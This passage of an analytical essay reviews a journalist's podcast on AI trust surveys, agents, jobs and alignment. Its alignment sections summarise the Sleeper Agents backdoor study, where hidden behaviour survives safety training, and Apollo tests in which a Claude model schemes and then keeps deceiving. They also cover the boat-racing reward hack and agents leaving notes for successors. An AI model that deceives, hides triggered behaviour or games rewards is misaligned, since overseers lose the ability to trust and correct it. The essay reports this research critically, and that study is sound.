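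Buolamwini makes a similar point, although she is known for her research on bias. In *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, an interview with Syed (2023), she encouraged travellers to refuse face scans at airports, partly because getting used to them brings state surveillance closer. Experts interviewed by Science Friday go further. They think reform isn't enough and want the police to stop using face recognition altogether. The main objection is that a ban would also prevent good uses, such as finding a missing child. Strict limits on who can search, and for what, might allow those uses, but only where courts or the press can enforce the limits.

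The old show had sometimes covered both sides of this. Its April 2023 episode on smart cities included a human rights researcher who studies surveillance in Iran and the official in charge of innovation in Las Vegas. In Kigali, the only guest was a police officer. His account is first-hand and probably hard to get, but a Rwandan lawyer or driver might have told Strong more about what the police do with the recordings.

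### What people tell pollsters about AI

Three SHIFT episodes were about surveys of public trust in AI. Richard Edelman, who runs the public relations firm Edelman, appeared in March 2024, and Alec Tyson of the Pew Research Center, a non-profit that studies public opinion, appeared two weeks later. Margot Edelman, who leads Edelman's technology practice, discussed a new poll in November 2025. The table gives the main results behind these episodes, along with results from a Pew survey with a broader question.

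| Survey | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman, November 2023 | About 32,000 people in 28 countries | Do you trust AI companies to do what is right? | 53% did overall, 35% in the US |
| Pew, February 2024 | 10,133 US adults | How much do you trust ChatGPT's information about the election? | 2% trusted it a great deal or quite a bit, 38% not much or not at all |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
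| Edelman, autumn 2025 | 5,000 people in five countries | Do you trust AI? | 87% in China, 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in the UK, 32% in the US |

In her notes for the Richard Edelman episode, Strong suggested that distrust, especially of AI, might be the most bipartisan thing about that year's election. Edelman's figures mostly support her. Only 38% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans trusted AI companies. Five years before the 2023 survey, half of Americans had trusted them.

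Edelman advises companies, including some that make AI, on how to win public trust, so it benefits when executives believe that trust is both low and valuable. The title of the November episode, "Without Trust, Innovation Stalls", is close to a sales pitch. Edelman's commercial interest doesn't make its numbers wrong, and Pew, which sells nothing to AI companies, also finds Americans wary. The claim that distrust stalls innovation is more doubtful. Pew found that 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT by February 2024 and 34% a year later, even though the public remained uneasy.

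The gap between China and the United States is also hard to interpret. Chinese respondents may have had better experiences with AI, or they may be more careful about criticising something their government promotes. High trust is good only if the system deserves it, and a poll measures only the trust. Similarly, Curious Thing's customers were apparently satisfied, but that didn't show that its product deserved their trust.

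In the same February 2024 Pew survey, 54% of Americans said that programs that generate text and images should credit the sources they rely on, and 14% said they don't need to.

### Working alongside agents

Strong's comparison with a hammer works less well for AI agents, which can act, for example by using software, as well as answer questions. She had already met a machine that didn't fit the comparison. In the MIT Sloan Management Review interview, she said that a Boston Dynamics robot had recently disobeyed her and that she had thought about it for days. She concluded that a robot caring for an elderly person would sometimes have to refuse an unsafe request.

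In March 2026 Strong interviewed Sam Ransbotham, who had interviewed her two years earlier, about a study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG. Ransbotham and colleagues surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries for *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (2025), and 76% thought of agentic AI as more like a co-worker than a tool. Some 35% said their organisations had begun using it, and another 44% said theirs planned to do so soon.

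The first figure is probably better evidence of how people talk about agents than of what agents can do. The adoption figure depends heavily on what counts as an agent and what counts as using one. In a McKinsey survey published the same month, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of agents in at least one part of the business, and 39% said theirs were experimenting with them. BCG and McKinsey both advise companies on adopting AI, so they have reason to welcome signs of rapid change. The choice of word still matters in practice, because a manager who thinks of an agent as a colleague may check its work less or forget that a person has to answer for its mistakes.

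Strong was cautiously optimistic about jobs in 2024. She told Reddy she didn't think AI would suddenly replace everyone, though she allowed that people might not always be needed. She gave the example of radiology, where some experts had said nobody should train, but the world ended up short of radiologists. The most famous of those experts, Geoffrey Hinton, made the prediction in 2016. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job.

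Two years later, she is right about "suddenly". American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month.

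However, AI may affect jobs more through reduced hiring than through layoffs. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. They attribute the gap to people whom companies never hired, and consider AI a possible cause. AI's effect is hard to separate from those of other causes, such as over-hiring during the pandemic and higher interest rates. Radiologists already had careers when the warnings began, so their experience may not reassure a graduate looking for a first office job.

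## Superintelligence and alignment in Strong's documentary and interviews

Strong's most ambitious project since she left MIT Technology Review is *The Race to Superintelligence*, the radio documentary that her Pulitzer Center grant paid for. She made it as a one-hour programme for public radio, where each station's news director decided whether to broadcast it. SHIFT then ran it in three parts on 9, 16 and 23 October 2024, and again in May, June and July 2025. The Pulitzer Center credits ten people, about twice as many as worked on an ordinary episode that autumn. The credits list the journalist Daniela Hernandez as a producer and, as usual on SHIFT, no editor.

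### An hour on the race

The Pulitzer Center's project summary, *The Race to Superintelligence* (2024), uses "superintelligence" to mean a future AI "capable of doing anything the human brain can do". Most writers on the subject use the word for an AI more capable than people, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in the 2014 book that made it popular. AI companies usually call human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AGI may quickly lead to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since a program as able as a person could run faster and in thousands of copies. But the difference matters for the predictions that prompted the documentary. Executives have given dates from a few years to a few decades away, and some of them are probably using different definitions.

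The first part covers how AI reached this point. Strong thanks one guest by name, Cade Metz of the New York Times, who wrote a history of the researchers behind modern AI. In May 2023 he broke the news that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about the technology. The second part covers threats, "perceived and real", from fears of extinction to the loss of trust, privacy and consent. The third covers the ethical problems and opportunities of systems already in use.

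Extinction therefore shares an eighteen-minute episode with three other large subjects, and it is unclear from the summary which threats Strong considers real. She could hardly have left extinction out, because the heads of companies developing AI had publicly acknowledged the risk. Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive signed a 2023 statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI". The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed it.

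Strong's aim was more modest. She told Big Valley Marketing that people don't feel they know enough to take part in decisions about AI, and she wanted everyone "to feel invited to the table". Through the programme, she would give listeners permission to ask what AI is, what is special about this moment and what they have seen before. That is a sensible use of an hour of public radio, though an unusual use of a grant for accountability reporting, which more often pays for an investigation.

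In August 2024 she also planned more hour-long programs, one on hiring and probably one on face recognition. Neither had appeared on SHIFT by mid-May 2026. The podcast did run the bookshop conversation with Schellmann about hiring, but it ran no new episode on face recognition. The most likely reason is money, because the fellowship lasted only ten months.

### A model taught to lie and a boat that wouldn't finish

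Strong has covered alignment research more directly in her interviews. The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people mean, which can differ from what they specify.

In the SHIFT episode *Unlearning Bad AI Behavior*, released on 17 January 2024, Michael Littman of Brown University discussed a new study of a model "taught to lie". Strong doesn't name the study in her notes, but the date and description fit "Sleeper Agents", which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, had published days earlier. They trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared, and then to misbehave. They then tried the usual remedies, such as training on good examples, rewarding good answers, and searching for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour so they could train against it.

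According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, the hidden behaviour could survive all of these. Searching for bad prompts sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger better and so hide the behaviour more effectively. In her notes, Strong promised to explore how such a model "might be brought back into line", a more hopeful view than this result supports.

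Hubinger's team deliberately trained its models to deceive, so the experiment can't show how often models become deceptive without such training. The survey also cites later tests that are more relevant to that question, which Apollo Research ran on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when questioned after scheming. But such tests usually give a model some reason to scheme, so they don't measure how often it would do so in ordinary use.

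Littman was a good choice of guest because he did not work on the study. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, describes him as a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, which trains software through rewards.

Brian Christian, a researcher at Oxford, gave Strong a broader account in an oral history released in February 2025 and rerun that August. The episode has the same title as his 2020 book, *The Alignment Problem*. Strong wrote in the SHIFT notes that people's instructions can go wrong both when they write code and when they give a machine examples to learn from. Christian's book includes a good case of each.

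In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, earned by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

The other case began in the 1990s, when Rich Caruana and colleagues used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

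Neither program was malicious, or even very capable. Christian treats such failures, along with biased risk scores in courts, as early forms of the problem that worries people about superintelligence. Someone picks a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the machine pursues it instead.

### Do overworked agents lose faith in the system?

In March 2026 Strong interviewed Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, about whether AI agents change their attitudes as they work. Hall had run an experiment with Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen. The economics blog Marginal Revolution covered it that February in *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026).

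Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment in which researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document. For half the agents, the manager quickly accepted the work and gave specific comments. The others had to revise adequate work five or six times and were told only that it still didn't fully meet the requirements. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's politeness, and whether agents were told that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced". They tested every combination in 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, each agent rated its agreement with political statements from 1 to 7.

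The agents that had to keep revising expressed less faith in the system. The shift was small, about 2 to 5% of the scale, or a few tenths of a point at most. It was largest in Sonnet, at 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium to large effect. A small shift can count as that large because Sonnet's answers varied little between sessions. Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models didn't. Unequal pay and a rude manager made no big difference.

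In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future versions of themselves. New agents read the notes before doing the easy version of the job, and those with overworked predecessors still showed some of the change. The notes rarely mentioned politics. One, by Gemini, advised its successor to look for "mechanisms of recourse or dialogue" in a new workplace. Hall and his colleagues call this result preliminary, but if it holds up, it may matter more than the main one, because many companies let agents keep notes between tasks and people may not read them closely.

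They also accept that the agents may be playing a role they learned from human writing about bad jobs, and some of the agents' writing suggested that they knew they were in a study. The harder job also combined repetition, unexplained rejection and a longer conversation, so it's unclear which of these changed the answers.

More importantly, the team measured opinions and not work. In her notes for the episode, Strong asked what happens if experience "changes the work product in ways we didn't predict", but the experiment can't show that. Three months later, Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that the lab still wanted to connect the finding "to actual behavior", for instance by checking whether an agent's politics affect its news summaries. He also said the treatment had moved attitudes "quite a bit", which is a generous description of a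 shift of a few tenths of a point.

Two episodes about alignment and ethics in one spring might suggest a new emphasis. In *AI Ethics Needs a Nightmare, Not a North Star*, Strong (2026) asked whether ethics programmes built on values such as fairness are "fundamentally broken" now that companies use AI agents. Her guest, Reid Blackman, is a former philosophy professor who runs an AI ethics consultancy. In *Unscripted with Reid Blackman* (Unscripted with Jeff Pedowitz, 2026), he argues that such programmes take a year or more to pass, are obsolete by then and rarely change behaviour. He wants companies to name the specific bad outcomes an agent could cause, then work out what training and resources would prevent them.

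For an agent that handles insurance claims, one nightmare might be refusing hundreds of valid claims before anyone notices. Staff can plan for that more easily than for "fairness". But they still need values to decide which nightmares matter, since an insurer may fear a lawsuit more than leaving a patient untreated. They also have to foresee the failure, and OpenAI's researchers hadn't expected the boat to go round in circles. Blackman sells this kind of advice. Strong's notes linked to his book and to an event where the two were due to speak two weeks later, so listeners could at least see the connection.

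### From Hinton and Marcus to SHIFT

"In Machines We Trust" presented two different fears about AI in the spring of 2023. On 26 April, MIT Technology Review released Strong's oral history with Gary Marcus, recorded at the TED conference in Vancouver. The live interview with Hinton, conducted by the magazine's AI editor, Will Douglas Heaven, followed in early May.

Hinton was afraid that AI would become too capable. People pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing, but identical copies of a neural network can each learn something different and share it directly. He also thought that a system able to set its own intermediate goals would learn that more control helps with almost any of them. Marcus thought current systems were unreliable and far from human intelligence. That year, he argued that they could still do great harm, for example by spreading falsehoods, if enough people used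 them.

Marcus returned to SHIFT in September 2023 and January 2025, but Hinton had not appeared on it by mid-May 2026. Superintelligence has not become a more prominent theme of the show. Of the 143 entries in the feed by mid-May 2026, seven were new episodes mainly about superintelligence, alignment or a pause in AI development, judging by their titles and notes. They are the interviews with Marcus about the pause letter and with Littman, the three parts of the documentary, and the episodes with Christian and Hall. Two of the seven came out in the show's first year, four in its second and one in the following eight months. Repeats bring the total to eleven, or 8% of the feed. Including Blackman's episode, Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence's on what AI can't replace, and both airings of the interview about *The Creator* would bring it to 10%.

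AI agents, by contrast, became a regular subject. Strong released nine new episodes about them between February 2025 and March 2026, seven of which featured executives from companies such as Amazon's cloud business, Salesforce and Intuit. The episodes covered agents' payments, legal work and network security, but only Hall's was mainly about whether an agent might stop doing what its owner wants. In October 2026, Strong released three new episodes about music rights, dairy farming and what religion can teach Silicon Valley about AI.

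### Present harms and the largest risks

Strong spends more time on the present because anyone can say anything about the future, and "you can't really argue with them because it hasn't happened yet", she told Big Valley Marketing. A reporter can look at how people use a system now and ask good questions about it. Someone the police wrongly arrested can describe what happened, and the company that made the software can answer for it. Schellmann could also repeat her German interview, whereas a prediction about the end of the world can't be tested that way.

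Other critics put this more sharply. In CECE's *Stop Worrying About AI Doomsday. Worry About This* (2026), a podcast from American University, the sociologist Alex Hanna points to centralised power, exploited workers and environmental damage as harms already happening. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, mock Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on AI as an existential threat. Many who share their view also suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful. That motive may explain some executives' warnings, but it explains Hinton's less well, since he left Google before he spoke out.

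The main objection to Strong's rule is that much of the evidence about the largest risks already exists. In June 2026, Reed, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, interviewed the founder of Resolution, a non-profit that studies how to control superintelligence. The leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling it. The founder thinks these plans could work but says nobody has a strong argument that they will. Journalists can check that today by asking a company what its plan is, what evidence supports it and what result would make the company stop. They can also scrutinize experiments like Hubinger's.

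Strong's comparison with seat belts also works less well for superintelligence. People could learn from car crashes because most of them survived to change the cars and the laws. If a mistake with superintelligence were permanent, waiting for a harm that reporters could check would mean waiting too long.

But a terrible possible outcome doesn't make a prediction reliable, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists showed. Resolution's founder also expects a "phase shift" once models pass human intelligence. If that happens, alarming or reassuring results from today's models may be a poor guide to later ones. Reporters would have good reason to cover the uncertainty, but little basis for telling listeners how likely a catastrophe is.

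Discussion of existential risk may draw less public concern away from AI's immediate harms than critics fear. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk didn't make people less worried about immediate harms. The two subjects still compete for airtime on a weekly show with a tiny staff, but Strong could cover the larger risks without giving up her standard of evidence, for instance by asking the executives who sell agents how they test for deception. Her notes for those seven episodes don't mention such tests.

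The future she set aside has also come closer. In August 2024 she said of AI that she knew "the ways in which it's still pretty stupid". METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the best model could complete tasks of about one hour by this measure. By February 2026, according to Free Systems, the length had been doubling roughly every seven months, and recent models could reliably handle work lasting several hours. Hall asked Claude to update a paper he had written in 2020 by collecting the new data and redoing the analyses, and he was surprised by what it could do. It made some mistakes but did well overall.

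Her remark is still partly true. Hall told Gilson about a study of the voting advice that AI models give in Japan. When a user claimed to have left-of-centre views, every model recommended the Japanese Communist Party. This is probably because Japan's major news outlets block AI models from their articles, while the party keeps the archives of its large newspaper open.
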